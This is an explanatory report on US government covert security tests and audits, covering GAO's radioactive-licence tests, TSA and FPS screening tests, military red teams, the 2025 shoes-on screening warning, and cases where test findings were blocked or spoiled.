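In the 2007 test, GAO set up two fake businesses with post office boxes for addresses. The NRC issued one of them a genuine licence for a category 4 quantity, according to *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program*, a presentation by a GAO official, Woodward (2017). The investigators altered the paper licence to raise the limit, and two suppliers then agreed to ship enough devices to reach category 3. The other business applied to a different regulator, which said it would visit the company's office before deciding, so GAO withdrew that application.

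The obvious fix was to visit applicants. From 2008 the NRC told its staff to visit every applicant they didn't already know, and the states had to do the same in 2009. The NRC also gave inspectors a 14-point checklist and told them to stop assuming applicants were honest. It built databases that sellers could use to check licences for categories 1 and 2, but sellers of category 3 material could still rely on a copy of the buyer's paper licence. NRC staff had recommended tracking category 3 sources too, but the proposal failed in 2009 when the commissioners split two to two.

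GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes the next test, in which investigators created three companies and rented empty premises for them. They applied for quantities just below category 2. They deliberately did nothing to make the premises look like working businesses, so a careful visit should have exposed all three.

Two of the three attempts to get a licence failed. One regulator asked for business documents that the investigators couldn't produce, and it couldn't verify the invented work history of the company's radiation safety officer. Another wanted to see proper storage and safety signs in place before issuing a licence. The third accepted promises that the company would do all this later, and its official handed over the licence at the end of the visit.

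Past performance reviews would have been a poor guide to which regulator would fail. The regulator that issued the licence was rated satisfactory in every area at its most recent NRC review. One of the two that refused had recently been under heightened oversight because of problems with its licensing staff.

With the genuine licence, the investigators got one seller to commit to supplying a category 3 source. They then altered the licence and got a similar commitment from a second seller. Together the two sources would have reached category 2. The fix to the application process had worked in two cases out of three, but the sellers' check still had the same weakness as in 2007.

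White (2016), a senior health physicist at the NRC, stressed on the agency's blog that GAO had succeeded in only one of its three attempts. That is a fair point about the site visits, but it is less reassuring about the whole system, because an attacker needs only one licence and can apply in several states.

GAO's investigators forged a licence for the third test instead of applying for one. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how they sent copies to two American sellers, paid the invoices and had category 3 sources delivered. The earlier tests had stopped at promises to sell. The investigators inspected each package and refused to accept it, so the material never left the control of the seller or the shipper.

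By then the NRC had carried out none of the recommendations from the 2016 test. One of them would have required sellers to check category 3 licences with the regulator or in the official database. There is some evidence that this would work. While preparing a related test of border controls, GAO tried to buy from a foreign seller who voluntarily asked the state regulator about the forged licence. The regulator recognised the fraud and called the FBI. One case can't establish how often the check would succeed, but here it exposed a forgery that two other sellers had accepted.

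The NRC could have ordered such checks immediately. Its officials said that the likely consequences of a category 3 dirty bomb didn't justify an emergency order, and planned a new rule for late 2023 at the earliest. The NRC and GAO disagreed partly because they counted different harms. The NRC considered prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which are unlikely at these quantities. GAO also counted economic damage and deaths during evacuations. It cited a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity but had cost $156 million.

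Meanwhile, the NRC reminded licence holders to follow the existing rules for checking buyers. The reminder could do little about the main weakness, which was that those rules let sellers rely on a paper copy of a licence. The commissioners later voted not to proceed with the draft rule. In June 2024 the NRC confirmed that nearly all work on GAO's related recommendations had stopped, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024). GAO then asked Congress to consider requiring the tracking and stronger licence checks.

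### What a second test adds

After other investigations fooled sellers in 2016 and 2022, it was much harder to believe that GAO had just found a couple of careless sellers in 2007. Repeating the test also showed that one repair, site visits, had partly worked and that nobody had made the other.

One purchase with a forged licence is enough to expose the weakness, but showing that a repair works takes far more tests. To be 95 percent confident that a trick now succeeds less than 10 percent of the time, investigators would have to try it 29 times and fail every time, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. GAO made three applications in 2016, and one succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 6 to 79 percent, so the reasons the other two regulators gave for refusing are more informative than the count.

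Measuring a partial improvement also takes many tests. If guards at federal buildings really missed 48 percent of items in 2024 and later halved that rate, GAO would need about 60 independent tests in each round, rather than the 27 it ran, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change.

Changing the scenario between tests may not show whether an earlier weakness was fixed. In the 2022 test, investigators forged a licence and learned that an attacker could skip the application process completely. They did not learn whether site visits had improved since 2016. New routes are worth testing because real attackers will look for them, but someone also has to retest the old ones.

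Sometimes investigators cannot test whether a fix worked. In 2006, GAO reported that its investigators had brought radioactive material into the United States with a fraudulent licence. The customs agency changed its procedures, but GAO found in 2008 and again in 2018 that the agency had not implemented the changes properly. The agency then revised its procedures again, and GAO approached sellers on four continents to test them. Some sellers referred the investigators to American subsidiaries, whose goods would not cross the border, and others wouldn't use the shipper that GAO had vetted for safety. GAO abandoned the test without learning whether the latest revisions worked.

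## Audits of whether agencies fixed what the tests found

Auditors who checked what agencies had done about their test findings mostly found missing deadlines, poor records and few retests. In 2008 and again in 2019, GAO reported that TSA had no dependable way to make its offices act on its own testers' findings. FPS kept such poor records that it could not work out why its guards failed. Testers found that only 1 of 20 known weaknesses in one military weapon system had been fixed. The audits are good evidence of how agencies handle findings, but most are weaker evidence of whether the weaknesses remain, because the auditors usually checked records and did not repeat the tests.

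### TSA's first 43 recommendations

GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) reports that TSA's Inspection office ran more than 20,000 covert tests between September 2002 and June 2007, at every commercial airport that TSA regulated. From March 2003, the office also gave Security Operations, which was in charge of screening, 43 recommendations for more training or for new or clearer procedures.

By the time of the audit, Security Operations had acted on 25 of the 43 recommendations. For the other 18, it had either done nothing or taken action that GAO couldn't connect to the recommendation. Neither office had a system for tracking the recommendations, so Security Operations compiled a summary of its actions only when GAO asked for one.

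Some of those 18 recommendations may have been bad ideas. GAO accepted that TSA had to weigh security against cost and customer service, and that some recommendations might not be feasible. But Security Operations had not consistently recorded why it took no action, so nobody could tell whether it had considered and rejected a recommendation or forgotten it.

It is also unclear whether the 25 actions worked, because neither office ran follow-up tests. When Inspection called for more training and Security Operations provided it, nobody retested screeners to see whether they had improved. Officials said TSA had other ways of checking but gave GAO no specifics.

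The overall pass rate could not replace a retest. TSA officials told GAO that they didn't want airports to pass every test, because a perfect score would mean the tests were too easy. If testers make the tests harder as screeners improve, the pass rate can stay the same even after screeners stop making their old mistakes.

None of the 43 recommendations concerned screening equipment, which may be partly because of how Inspection recorded its results. Its testers did not systematically note equipment failures, partly because an alarm might fail to sound because the dummy bomb was badly made. In tests of checked bags, a test was invalid if the tester blamed the failure on a faulty machine, which was fair to the screener but left broken machines out of the results.

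GAO recommended recording the causes of all failures, including equipment failures, and DHS agreed. Six years later, the department's inspector general audited checked-baggage screening and found that TSA still had no process for identifying why equipment failed a test. Roth later told senators that TSA also had no independent way to check whether its explosive-detection machines worked to the correct standard.

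DHS accepted GAO's other 2008 recommendations. It promised a directive requiring managers to formally review every covert-test recommendation, and a database to track what happened to each. GAO had also asked for a way to check whether fixes worked, such as follow-up tests. The department answered that a new programme of studies on screener performance would consider recommendations from covert tests, which was a weaker commitment than retesting.

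### Nine weaknesses in a new process

TSA began its central process for fixing weaknesses, the Security Vulnerability Management Process, in 2015. Inspection officials said that before then they didn't know what resources other offices had and lacked the authority to make those offices share them. The new process was supposed to track each weakness until it was fully addressed.

Under this process, a policy office at headquarters sends each weakness to one of two groups. The heads of TSA's offices handle weaknesses that threaten the whole transport system or TSA's ability to do its job, and a team drawn from all the offices handles the rest. The group that receives a weakness identifies the offices it affects, and one of those offices becomes its owner, responsible for planning and leading the repair.

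Inspection had submitted nine weaknesses when GAO took stock in September 2018.

| Position in September 2018 | Weaknesses | Time since submission |
|---|---|---|
| Closed after a policy change | 1 | 2 years, up to closure |
| Open, with an owner | 5 | 9, 9, 18, 26 and 30 months |
| Open, without an owner until that month | 3 | 4, 5 and 7 months |

The headquarters policy office was responsible for enforcing deadlines but had not set any. The process's charter also didn't specify who should alert senior managers when work stopped. For two of the five weaknesses with owners, TSA's records didn't consistently show when the owner had taken over, so GAO couldn't work out how long those weaknesses had gone without an owner.

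TSA blamed turnover for slow fixes, and turnover had delayed two of them by more than two years. One was delayed partly by a change in the agency's leadership in 2016, and the other by turnover in the office leading the work. GAO pointed out that TSA could set long deadlines for complicated fixes and adjust them if necessary.

GAO wrote in its summary that none of the nine weaknesses had been "formally resolved through this process". At the June 2019 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, Cummings stressed the word "none" and added that this meant not one had been resolved in four years. That made TSA's record sound worse than it was. TSA had closed one of the nine, although GAO did not credit the process for it. Three of the others had been in the process for seven months or less when GAO counted them. It is harder to excuse TSA for the cases that had been open for 18, 26 and 30 months.

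A weakness could be partly or even wholly repaired while its case stayed open. TSA said in September 2018 that it had almost finished one of the two delayed repairs and that the office responsible for the other was drafting a final proposal. The stopgaps that Inspection helped arrange may also have reduced the danger in some cases. Some of the nine weaknesses GAO counted may therefore have been less dangerous than when testers found them. The count still suggests a serious problem, because TSA had lasting repairs in progress for only three of the eight open cases.

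Secrecy makes the delays hard for outsiders to judge. GAO's auditors could see the classified details, but the public version of their report doesn't describe most of the weaknesses. GAO wrote that some of Inspection's findings affected the whole aviation system and could have serious consequences. TSA officials said the agency was reluctant to accept any weakness that could lead to a catastrophe such as the loss of an aircraft. Readers of the public report can't tell whether the case that had been open for 30 months was among the serious ones, or whether a stopgap had already removed most of the danger.

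### What TSA changed after the 2019 audit

GAO made nine recommendations in its 2019 report, which are separate from the nine weaknesses. Only two dealt with the process for managing weaknesses, and the other seven covered how TSA chose, ran and learned from its tests. None required TSA to fix a particular weakness, so TSA could implement all nine without closing any of Inspection's cases.

TSA acted on the two process recommendations within months. In June 2019 it gave GAO the revised charter with the 60-day limit for naming an owner. The three weaknesses that lacked owners in 2018 had all already waited longer than that. In September TSA added an executive sponsor for each weakness and quarterly reviews. Repairs that fall behind schedule now go to a committee that includes the head of TSA and the deputy.

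These are sensible answers to the problems GAO found. If an owner leaves, the sponsor and deadlines remain, and someone senior should notice that the work has stopped. But when GAO testified that June, TSA still hadn't closed any of the nine weaknesses by fixing them under the process. GAO later closed both recommendations, but didn't say in its explanation whether TSA had fixed the weaknesses that were still open.

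TSA made the rest of the changes by August 2020. In April 2020 it began sending Index Testing results to airport security directors and including them in the process for managing weaknesses. It also replaced the vague categories testers had used to explain failures with a list of causes specific to each procedure, which should make it easier to choose the right fix.

TSA had a much better record of changing its training. Between May 2015 and June 2019, it used covert tests and reports of emerging threats to identify 62 potential risks that might call for new training. It changed training in response to 56 of them, affecting 40 courses, according to HSToday's report on a GAO review. This is good evidence that TSA did not simply ignore its test results, though new training is probably the easiest response to a finding, since it doesn't require TSA to buy machines or get several offices to agree.

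TSA was slower to finish the work recommended after the inspector general's 2017 tests of checkpoints at 20 airports. It agreed with all eight recommendations, but by June 2019, 21 months after the report, it had completed the work on only one, according to a DHS OIG official's testimony to the House, *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019). At least one of the others was still unresolved in 2020, meaning that TSA had agreed with the recommendation but the two sides had not settled what TSA would do about it.

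Members of Congress tried to put deadlines and retests into law. A House bill printed in the Congressional Record (2019) would have required TSA to set a deadline for each repair and then covertly retest the same operation within 180 days. The bill introduced in June 2025 had the same 180-day limit, so the requirement had evidently not become law by then.

### Why federal guards failed their tests

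FPS has less direct control than TSA over fixing the failures its tests find, because private companies employ the roughly 13,000 guards it oversees. When a guard misses a weapon in a test, FPS has to work out what went wrong and make sure the company corrects it. GAO found in its 2025 audit that FPS had trouble doing both.

FPS staff reported tests inconsistently and often gave no specific cause that anyone could act on. A guard who misses a baton in a bag may not have recognised it on the X-ray, may have been looking away, or may have seen it and let it through. If staff record only the miss, the company will probably send the guard on a general refresher course, which may have nothing to do with the mistake. GAO found that the training given to guards after a failed test did not consistently address the cause.

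The poor records also kept FPS from finding patterns across its tests. If it had reliably recorded the causes of failures, its roughly 500 results could have shown whether most failures happened at the X-ray machine, at the metal detector or during hand searches. FPS could then have directed its training to the worst problem.

GAO recommended that FPS improve its test records, make sure that companies' corrective training fits the cause of each failure, and regularly analyse the results to help guards find more. The department agreed with all three recommendations. In 2025 the House passed a bill on guard testing.

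In May 2026 FPS sent GAO documents in support of all three, but GAO kept the recommendations open. FPS promised in a memo to document, analyse and track all test data, without explaining how it would make sure the data were accurate or who would analyse them. Although the recommendation on corrective training concerned the companies, FPS sent documents about the duties of its own inspectors. GAO often accepts documents as proof of action, as it did with TSA's charter, but here it checked whether they contained what it had asked for.

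The fourth recommendation was about the Post Tracking System, which was itself meant to fix a weakness. FPS introduced it in 2018 to check remotely, in real time, that a qualified guard was at each post. In April 2022 tests, the system failed to complete 782 of 1,487 selected tasks, or 53 percent. FPS officials told GAO that they had since resolved most of the problems but provided no documents to support this, and FPS still relied on the paper records the system was supposed to replace.

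Some government offices could not open because they did not have enough guards. From 2022 the Internal Revenue Service closed 30 of its taxpayer help centres for a full day, and the Social Security Administration closed offices on 510 occasions. Officials at both agencies said that immediate warnings from the system would have helped them respond, although it would not have supplied the missing guards. In May 2026, eight years after introducing the system, the department was still deciding whether to fix or replace it.

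### Retests of military systems

The US Department of Defense has cyber red teams that attack its computer networks. Other testers look for weaknesses in weapon systems the department is still developing. Later testers who still have access can check a known weakness directly, without having to restage an encounter at a checkpoint.

One such check produced the clearest evidence in any of these audits that weaknesses went unfixed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) cites a test report in which only 1 of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment had been fixed. The testers had examined the system itself, so the result didn't depend on what an official had entered in a tracking database.

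The figure comes from a single system that GAO cited as an example, so it doesn't mean that the military leaves 95 percent of known weaknesses unfixed. But according to WABE's *Cyber Tests Showed 'Nearly All' New Pentagon Weapons Vulnerable To Attack*, known but unfixed weaknesses were common in the systems GAO reviewed, as were passwords that testers could guess in seconds.

In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) published a follow-up to its 2012 audit of the military's cyber red teams. The military was still inconsistent about fixing the weaknesses the teams found, according to Nextgov's *DOD's Inconsistent Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities Is a Waste, Pentagon's Watchdog Says* (2020). Part of the inspector general's argument was that the department gets little return on the money it spends on a red team if nobody fixes what the team finds.

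The military's rules were part of the problem. After the 2020 audit, the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, agreed to rewrite an instruction and a manual to require military organisations to address the weaknesses that red teams found and report what they had done. This suggests that, eight years after the first audit, the rules still had no clear requirement to do so.

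Four recommendations from the 2020 audit remained open in June 2026, according to DoD OIG (2020). One called for Southern Command, which runs US military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, to rank its unrepaired weaknesses by risk, repair the most dangerous at once and set dates for the others. Southern Command may have repaired most of them and still have been unable to close the recommendation, because it covers every unrepaired weakness that red teams and similar assessments had identified.

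In the other three open recommendations, the inspector general asked the department to work out how many red teams and staff it needed, what training they should have, and which basic tools they should use. These gaps could affect repairs as well as new tests, because an understaffed team has less time to recheck old weaknesses.

DoD OIG counted 656 cybersecurity recommendations from its current and earlier summary reports and found that the department had done enough to close 197 of them, or 30 percent. The other 459 were still open in August 2020, some of them since 2011. Most of these recommendations probably did not come from red-team tests. Any backlog also includes recent recommendations that nobody has had time to act on, so these figures don't show what share the military never carries out.

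DoD OIG's *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) was to examine how the military responded to weaknesses found while testing new equipment and systems. The inspector general appears to have dropped the audit in January 2020, since the memo about it is filed as a termination. If completed, it might have shown whether the system with 19 unrepaired weaknesses was typical.

### Badges for airport workers

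Covert tests in 2012 showed that people without clearance could get to aircraft and checked baggage. Airport operators issue the badges that open secure areas closed to passengers, TSA vets the workers, and TSA inspectors check that the operators follow the rules. Audits of this badge system show how TSA behaves when someone else has to fix the problem, though they are not covert tests.

DHS OIG (2016) found that TSA's inspections had overstated how well airports controlled their badges. TSA maintained that most airports controlled them adequately, but its inspectors relied on what the airports reported. Special TSA inspections in 2015 and the auditors' own tests showed that airports did not always keep proper track of badges after issuing them. The inspector general made three recommendations to improve TSA's oversight.

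Ten years later, the same office found that some operators were giving workers badges before TSA had finished vetting them. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that TSA had failed to enforce its rules at about 20 airports. The earlier problem was losing track of badges, but in both cases TSA failed to make sure that airports followed the rules.

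The fullest press account of the audit is Bureaucracy Times' *TSA Let Uncleared Airport Workers Access Secure Areas, Watchdog Finds* (2026). In one case, an operator issued a worker a badge on 27 November 2023, before TSA had finished its check. On 13 December TSA sent a notice that the worker should not have one. TSA could not confirm that the worker was allowed to work in the United States, and in March it rejected the extra documents the worker had supplied. The operator did not cancel the badge until 24 May 2024, more than five months after the notice. The auditors did not find that the worker had committed a crime or posed a terrorist threat.

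The auditors also examined 4,658 inspection records from fiscal years 2021 to 2024. TSA's rules required follow-up inspections when inspectors found that an operator had issued badges too early. TSA did not consistently carry out these inspections, so it couldn't be sure that operators had cancelled the badges or corrected their procedures. Some violations continued for as long as 1,082 days, almost three years.

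TSA imposed light penalties and fined nobody, although its rules allowed tougher sanctions for serious violations. It took seven enforcement actions against six operators. It counselled one, asked two for plans to correct the problem and sent four warning notices to the other three. It imposed no penalty in another 19 instances, involving 14 operators.

TSA needed the further inspections to tell operators that had corrected their mistake from those that had ignored the warning. Without them, it had little basis for deciding which operators deserved a tougher penalty. A warning may be enough for an operator that made one mistake and promptly cancelled the badge, and fining every operator would have done little good if TSA still didn't check what happened next.

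## The 2025 shoe-screening warning and other findings that were blocked or spoiled

Auditors can count the findings an agency has left open, but their reports seldom show who stopped the work or how. A few cases are documented well enough to show both. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security restricted a warning about shoe screening so tightly that its inspector general couldn't discuss it with TSA, the agency that would have to fix the problem. Before 2001, the FAA's red team was ordered not to write up some of its findings, according to one of its leaders. At an airport and a nuclear weapons plant, staff learned about tests in advance, which made the results useless. These cases don't show how often findings are lost, because outsiders usually hear about a blocked finding only if somebody complains or leaks it.

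### The new policy and the warning

Most passengers at American airports had been taking off their shoes since 2006. The rule stemmed from Richard Reid's attempt to set off explosives in his shoes on a flight to Miami in December 2001. On 8 July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, announced that travellers could keep their shoes on. According to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026), the department expected shorter waits and said better technology and several layers of security would keep standards as high as before.

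By late August the department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, had results from covert checkpoint tests that cast doubt on this. On 26 August, seven weeks after the announcement, he sent Noem a "seven-day letter". Inspectors general use these letters for especially serious problems, and the head of the agency must by law forward them to Congress within seven days. The finding was time-sensitive and needed swift corrective action, according to a letter from Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, published in her office's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*.

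The testers' findings are known only from leaks. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that "some" of TSA's full-body scanners can't scan shoes, in a passage quoted in Raw Story's *Kristi Noem caught covering up key flaw in her own security policy*. Other outlets used stronger words when they repeated the claim. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder* has "most" of the scanners, and IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* (2026) has "many". "Some" is the safest version because it was the Journal's word. The Journal used "most" in the same sentence, but for the share of passengers who go through body scanners.

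The finding is plausible. Under the old rule, shoes went through the X-ray machine with the bags, so it mattered less whether the body scanner could see into them. Once passengers kept their shoes on, a scanner that couldn't check them left a gap unless TSA added some other check. According to the Journal's sources, the report called this a new vulnerability that the policy had inadvertently created. The sources didn't say how often testers got something through in a shoe.

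### Thirteen readers

On 18 September the department classified the finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people. According to CBS News, which reviewed the inspector general's correspondence, they were three members of Congress, two of the inspector general's staff, seven department employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President. None was a TSA leader. Sharing the finding further required Noem's written permission.

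Leaving TSA's leaders off the list of readers made the weakness much harder to repair, because TSA runs the checkpoints. There was a reasonable case for keeping the list short, since both the 2015 and the 2017 checkpoint results had leaked. But TSA's leaders already handle classified test results, so excluding them gave only a little extra protection against leaks.

The seven department employees could have ordered a repair without showing TSA the finding, for instance by telling it to bring back the old rule. But they would have had trouble designing a subtler fix without TSA's specialists, who know which airports have which scanners, what other equipment is available and how a new step would affect the queues. Cuffari wrote in February 2026 that his office had been unable to discuss the substance of the audit with TSA since the September memo. He asked Noem to withdraw the limit so that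 his auditors could talk to the people responsible for fixing the problem, but CBS News reports that she did not.

The limit also kept information from people who might have pressed for a fix. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, arranged a classified briefing in 2025 with senior department officials for members of both parties. Grassley told the Senate in *Prepared Opening Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* that Cuffari declined to attend because he believed the memo prevented it. Grassley had also asked GAO to review the matter, but GAO couldn't obtain the report or reach the relevant TSA staff.

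Cuffari issued the final report on 1 November. The department had sent no technical comments on the draft, though these are the usual way to correct an auditor's mistakes. Its management decision was due within 90 days, by 30 January 2026, but didn't arrive in time. The funding lapse that left TSA's staff unpaid can't explain the missed deadline, because it began in mid-February.

However, TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, testified under oath that she had read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with its findings and recommendations, according to Duckworth's letter. If so, she knew enough to state her agreement in a management decision, which weakens the claim that secrecy alone stopped the process. She may still have lacked permission to discuss the finding with her staff or the auditors, which would have made a repair plan hard to write. The published letters don't make clear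 how she came to read the report or what she was allowed to do with it.

### The department's defence

Noem answered the criticism at a Senate hearing on 3 March 2026. *Grassley Questions Noem at DHS Oversight Hearing*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, quotes her as saying that "all the recommendations" had "already been implemented" and that the report contained "flawed data". She also said that nothing prevented the inspector general from briefing Congress if he followed the rules for classified documents. Grassley had asked whether a planned $1 billion investment in checkpoints was related to the report. Noem didn't answer directly, saying that the checkpoints needed the money because they hadn't had a significant upgrade in more than a decade.

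The department denied that Noem had ignored or suppressed the finding. According to IBTimes UK, spokespeople for the department and TSA called the report misleading and said the decision to let people keep their shoes on was based on careful risk assessments, some from earlier administrations. They also cited more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the change had not made airports less safe. The White House press secretary said President Trump still had full confidence in Noem.

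A thousand tests could be strong evidence, but only if enough of them involved threats hidden in shoes and used the scanners in question. The department gave no breakdown of the tests and no miss rate, and the reported remarks don't make clear how many tests came after the policy changed. The department also didn't say publicly which data in the auditors' report were flawed. An error could matter a great deal if it concerned what each scanner can detect, but hardly at all if it concerned the number of airports.

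The day after Noem testified, Cuffari sent McNeill a memo that partly contradicted Noem's testimony. He wrote that his office had received no information, "written or oral", from the department or TSA to support the claim that they had acted on the recommendations. He asked for documents on what they had done about each one. His office had sent letters in December and February and received no answer.

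Both accounts could be true, because Cuffari's memo shows only that the department had not given him evidence of a repair. TSA could, for example, have started swabbing some passengers' shoes for traces of explosives without telling him. But the department could easily have proved its case, since an inspector general's staff can read classified documents and two of them were on the department's own list of approved readers. It sent no records over several months, which makes Noem's claim hard to believe, especially the word "all".

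Noem's remark about briefing Congress is also hard to reconcile with her department's memo. If she was willing to let Cuffari brief members other than the three on the list, she could have given him the written permission the memo required. Four days before she testified, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, had publicly demanded that Cuffari be allowed to brief its members. He also asked TSA to explain whether and how it had closed the gap (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Endangering Nation’s Aviation Security*, 2026).

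### Where the recommendations stand

Trump announced on 5 March that he was removing Noem, and Markwayne Mullin replaced her later that month. On 3 April Duckworth wrote to McNeill that TSA had still not submitted the management decision. She demanded that TSA withdraw the policy until it had taken corrective action and the inspector general had confirmed with new tests that the action worked. WTOP's report on her letter described the recommended fixes as "open and unresolved".

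That is the latest public status of the recommendations themselves. Their number is also uncertain. Particle.news' *DHS Watchdog Flags Security Gap After Noem Ended TSA Shoes-Off Rule*, an automated summary of press reports, puts it at four.

Mullin kept the policy. He defended it on 18 November 2026 at a House Homeland Security Committee hearing on threats to the country 25 years after the September 2001 attacks. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, called a classified briefing on the matter "very concerning", and Mullin replied that the change had never put anyone at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*).

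Mullin could see the classified evidence and it wasn't his job to protect Noem's reputation, so his view deserves some weight. But "never" is a much stronger claim than saying TSA has since fixed the problem. If some scanners couldn't check shoes in August 2025, his claim could be true only if something else at the checkpoint reliably caught what they missed. The auditors ran their tests at working checkpoints and still thought the gap was serious enough for an urgent letter. A retest with threats hidden in shoes would be the best way to settle the disagreement, but neither side has published one.

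### Secrecy or self-interest

The correspondence documents one cause of the delay well. The department restricted a finding, which kept the auditors from working with the agency that had to act on it, and the usual exchange of drafts, comments and plans never took place. A restriction meant only to prevent leaks could have caused the same delay, so this explanation doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

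A second possible explanation is that Noem had a stake in the policy, which she had announced herself and which was among her most popular decisions. Reversing it a few weeks later because of a failed test would have been embarrassing. A seven-day letter goes to the head of the department, so the warning went to the person with perhaps the most to lose from acting on it. The Daily Beast, citing the Journal's sources, linked the episode to a wider habit of putting Noem's public image first.

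The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. No published document shows Noem restricting the finding to protect herself, and the department denies it. The timing fits a genuine worry about leaks equally well. The department's long silence after September is more suspicious than the restriction, because concern about leaks doesn't explain why it didn't reply to an inspector general who had already read the report.

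The department's silence about the shoe finding may have had less to do with Noem's policy than with a general fight over the inspector general's powers. On 2 March 2026 Cuffari told Congress in a letter, released by Peters (2026), that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. He listed 11 cases in which it had denied or delayed access to records, including databases on border crossings and airline passengers. The letter doesn't mention the shoe finding.

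The department blamed Cuffari for that dispute. It told The Hill that access to classified information requires a need to know, that other agencies own some of the data, and that he had refused to define the scope of an investigation. Experts interviewed by the newspaper said inspectors general don't always have to provide a document defining the scope. Whoever was right, a disagreement over which databases auditors may search is a poor reason not to answer a report they have already finished.

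The law lets a secretary formally stop an audit for reasons of national security, but she must give the inspector general her reasons in writing, and he must then notify the president and Congress. Cuffari wrote that no secretary had ever sent him such a notice. Restricting who can read a finding can delay a repair almost as effectively as cancelling the audit, and the secretary doesn't have to defend that decision to Congress.

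### The FAA's red team before 2001

In an older case, the testers' own managers allegedly didn't want the results. After the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the FAA set up a red team to test airport security as terrorists might. Bogdan Dzakovic, an FAA special agent, helped lead it in the years before the attacks of September 2001. In May 2003, he told the 9/11 Commission that the team had got past security up to 90 percent of the time and that senior FAA officials knew this and did little about it.

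He alleged that managers ordered the team not to write up some of its findings and not to retest airports with especially bad results. He also said that the FAA began warning airports when the team was coming. If he was right, the FAA blocked both reports that could have prompted repairs and retests that could have shown whether the repairs worked.

Dzakovic took his complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, and the office had the Department of Transportation investigate. The investigation, whose results were announced in 2003, concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and so endangered the public, but it did not establish the deliberate cover-up he alleged. It is therefore unclear why the findings went unfixed. Managers may have buried them to spare the airlines, which would have borne much of the cost of better screening.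 Or they may simply have had no system for turning the team's reports into orders to the airlines, much as TSA had no system for tracking its testers' recommendations a few years later.

People have often linked the ignored warnings to the 2001 attacks. In CBS News Boston's *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* (2026), a former FAA special agent argues that the attacks should never have happened because the government knew about the vulnerabilities. The government did know that screening was weak, as GAO had reported it publicly in 2000. But fixing what the red team found might not have stopped the hijackers. The team mostly tried to get guns and bombs through, while the rules in 2001 allowed passengers to carry small knives, so even a screener who did the job perfectly could have let one on board.

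### Tests that staff knew about

Advance warning spoils a test before it can produce a valid finding. A few people have to be told, because police who didn't know about the test might shoot someone carrying a fake bomb. But sometimes one of the people told, or someone else who spots the tester, alerts the checkpoint staff.

The best-documented example is San Francisco's airport, where a private company screens passengers under TSA's supervision. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that company and TSA officials had spoiled covert tests there between August 2003 and May 2004. They tracked the testers on surveillance cameras and on foot, and gave screeners descriptions of them. Both groups had reason to want good results, since the company was being judged on them and TSA's local managers were responsible for the checkpoints.

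Headquarters can also tip off screeners, perhaps without intending to cheat. In April 2006 TSA's operations office sent airport security directors a message warning of possible security tests and describing some of the people involved. At a House hearing the following year, Kip Hawley, then head of TSA, said the message was meant to alert airports to people who might be probing security while pretending to be testers. That explanation is believable, but a test is no longer covert once the screener has read a description of the testers.

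Guards at nuclear sites face a different kind of test, in which a mock attack force tries to break in. They know an exercise is coming, because surprising armed guards could get somebody killed, but they aren't supposed to know the attackers' plan. In June 2003 the guards at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which stores weapons-grade uranium, did better than computer simulations had predicted, which made the site's manager suspicious. The Department of Energy's inspector general reported in January 2004 that two of the guard force's staff had seen the simulations of the attack scenarios shortly before the exercise, and judged the results tainted and unreliable.

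Current and former guards told the investigators that such cheating went back to the 1980s. Some said they had learned in advance which building the attackers would target, and that guards had tampered with the laser equipment that registers who has been shot. These recollections, some of them many years old, are weaker evidence than the records of the 2003 exercise, but they came from participants and suggest that earlier exercises were also compromised.

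Even occasional tip-offs can badly distort a detection rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screeners catch 30 percent of testers they don't expect and 90 percent of those they do. If they hear about one test in three beforehand, the recorded rate is 50 percent. If the tip-offs then stop, the rate will drop to 30 percent and security will seem to have worsened. A tip-off before a retest is especially harmful, because officials may conclude that a repair worked and close the finding.

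In 2019, GAO found a gap between airports' own test results and those of outside teams, which is a better guide than these cases to how widespread the problem might be. Tip-offs could explain some of that gap, but so could local testers hiding the items less carefully.

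## Experiments on why screeners miss weapons

Even when a finding reaches the right people and they retrain every screener, as TSA did in 2015, testers may still get through. One reason is that people miss a target more often when few of the bags or pictures they search contain one, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Warning people about the effect doesn't remove it, and most remedies tried in laboratories have failed. The most promising remedy is to show screeners fake threats more often, but this may help only with real threats that look like the fakes.

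### Rare targets

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for a tool among other objects in pictures somewhat like X-rayed bags. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and his colleagues suggested that after many pictures without a tool, people start giving up before they have had enough time to find one.

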